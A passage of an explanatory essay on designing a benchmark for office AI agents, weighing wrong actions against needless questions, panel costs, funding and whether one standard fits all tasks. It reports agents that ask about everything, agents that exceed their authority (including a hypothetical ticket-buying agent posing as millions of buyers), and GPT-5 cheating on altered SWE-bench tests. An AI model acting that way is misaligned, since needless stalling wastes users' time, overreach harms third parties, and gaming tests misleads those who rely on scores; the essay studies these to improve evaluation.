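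If the benchmark reported only the share of entries handled as Maya wanted, the agent that asks about everything would rank first. But answering ten questions takes Maya about as long as clearing the calendar herself. Most people would prefer the last agent, despite its mistake about the dentist.

The obvious fix is to subtract something for needless questions:

score = 1 − (wrong entries + c × needless questions) ÷ 10

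Here c is the penalty for a needless question as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong entry. If c is 0.1, the agent that always asks scores 0.91 and the last agent scores 0.90. If c is 0.2, the agent that always asks drops to 0.82 and the last agent stays at 0.90. The two tie when c is one ninth, about 0.11, so whoever picks c decides which agent ranks higher. Maya might choose a high value, while a company whose agent sends bank transfers might choose one near zero.

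The benchmark should therefore report the three error rates separately so that buyers can weigh them. It should also report the share of entries handled correctly, because an agent that did nothing would make none of the three errors but would still leave six meetings on Maya's calendar.

As Schneier on Security suggests, a second version of the item could give a different reason for the same request. If Maya wrote that she was going into the hospital next week, the agent should also clear the dental appointment and the presentation, and somebody else would have to collect her son. An agent that had only learned to leave personal appointments alone would pass the first version and fail the second.

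### Design choices

AILuminate's record suggests how a steward could set up such a benchmark. The middle column of the table gives evidence, and the last column gives untested proposals.

| Choice | Evidence | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How to establish intent | AILuminate's training labels don't show whether the three annotators agreed | Record the user's wishes before the test, and publish how the panel split |
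| How to renew tasks | SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and Zhong and colleagues used an AI model to alter tests automatically | Replace some tasks every six months, mainly by changing the background |
| Who may see the tasks | Secrecy protects AILuminate's prompts but also hides its mistakes | Keep current tasks secret, publish retired ones and let an independent auditor see everything |
| Who chooses the systems | MLCommons leaves out some systems when providers object, and its public grades cover models from 2024 | The steward chooses widely used agents and tests them without asking permission |
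| Who pays | Sponsors supplied 57% of MLCommons' revenue in 2024 | Buyers and a public agency pay most of the cost, with a limit on each developer's share |
| How to publish results | AILuminate's overall grade can hide a Poor grade in one category | Publish each error rate with its margin of error, and name the exact model, instructions and tools |
| Who relies on the score first | OpenAI acted on its own scope test, but there is little sign that buyers act on AILuminate grades | A large company that buys office agents writes the error rates into its contracts |

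Finding out what people want is probably affordable. If 20 people each spent five minutes on each of 300 tasks, the work would take 500 hours and cost $20,000 at $40 an hour. Building realistic copies of calendars, inboxes and payment systems would probably cost much more. A panel of 20 is large enough only for clear cases, because if 16 of the 20 agree on an answer, the share in the wider population could be from about 55% to 95%. The steward would also need panels from several countries to avoid repeating AILuminate's reliance on American norms.

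Measuring error rates precisely would require many test runs. To distinguish reliably between an agent that exceeds its authority in 1% of tasks and one that does so in 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 independent runs of each. Running 300 tasks eight times gives about that many runs, but they aren't independent, because an agent that misreads a task once will tend to misread it again. An early version of the benchmark should probably report only large differences between agents.

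Naming the instructions and tools matters because the same model can behave very differently when they change, as GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% shows. The steward could test each agent twice, once as its developer sells it and once with common instructions. The first result would show buyers how the product behaves, and the second would make it easier to compare the underlying models.

Funding is the weakest part of the plan. Buyers have the same reason as developers to let someone else pay, and a public agency's budget can disappear after an election. A steward could offer paying buyers something others don't get, such as tests of an agent with the buyer's own settings. Developers could still contribute, but the benchmark should be able to continue if any one of them stops.

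Companies that buy office agents seem the most promising first users of a shared benchmark because they bear much of the damage from an agent's mistakes. If an agent cancels lunch with an important client, the company could lose that client's business. Many companies in McKinsey's survey saw security and risk as an obstacle to using agents widely, so some might welcome a test that covered their own tasks.

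This argument is weaker for overreach. Schneier on Security describes a hypothetical agent that buys a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers. Its user gets the ticket at other fans' expense, so the user may have no complaint. Regulators would probably have to ask for the overreach part of the score, much as pedestrian protection in cars needed pressure from outside the market. They could start by requiring developers to publish it, without setting a pass mark.

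### Is a single standard a good idea?

Critics could object that intent should not have a single standard, because what people mean depends on who they are and what they are doing. A law firm may want its agent to check with it before sending each email, while a programmer may want one that works all night without asking questions. If every developer trained for the same benchmark, agents might converge on a compromise that suits neither. The benchmark's panel would also in effect decide what a reasonable person wants, even for people very different from its members.

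This is a good argument against one universal score, but a weaker one against narrow benchmarks for particular tasks, such as managing a calendar, fixing software or paying invoices. Schneier on Security also expects different fields to need several benchmarks. Within one task, the background can state what kind of user is making the request, and the steward can drop items where the panel can't even agree on whether to ask. If that removed most of the items, the critics would be right about that task.

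Existing results suggest the benchmarks would have to be quite narrow. When Zhong and colleagues changed one expected answer in each task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the shorter programming tasks. The two sets also came with different tools, but both are programming tasks, so even "coding" may be too broad a category for one score.

A narrow benchmark has fewer users to pay for it and fewer journalists to notice a missing result than a broad one. A steward could use the same panels, software and publishing rules for several narrow benchmarks, and begin with one task that many companies already give to agents. Managing calendars would be a reasonable choice, since most office workers can say what they would have wanted and a mistake in a test copy does no harm.
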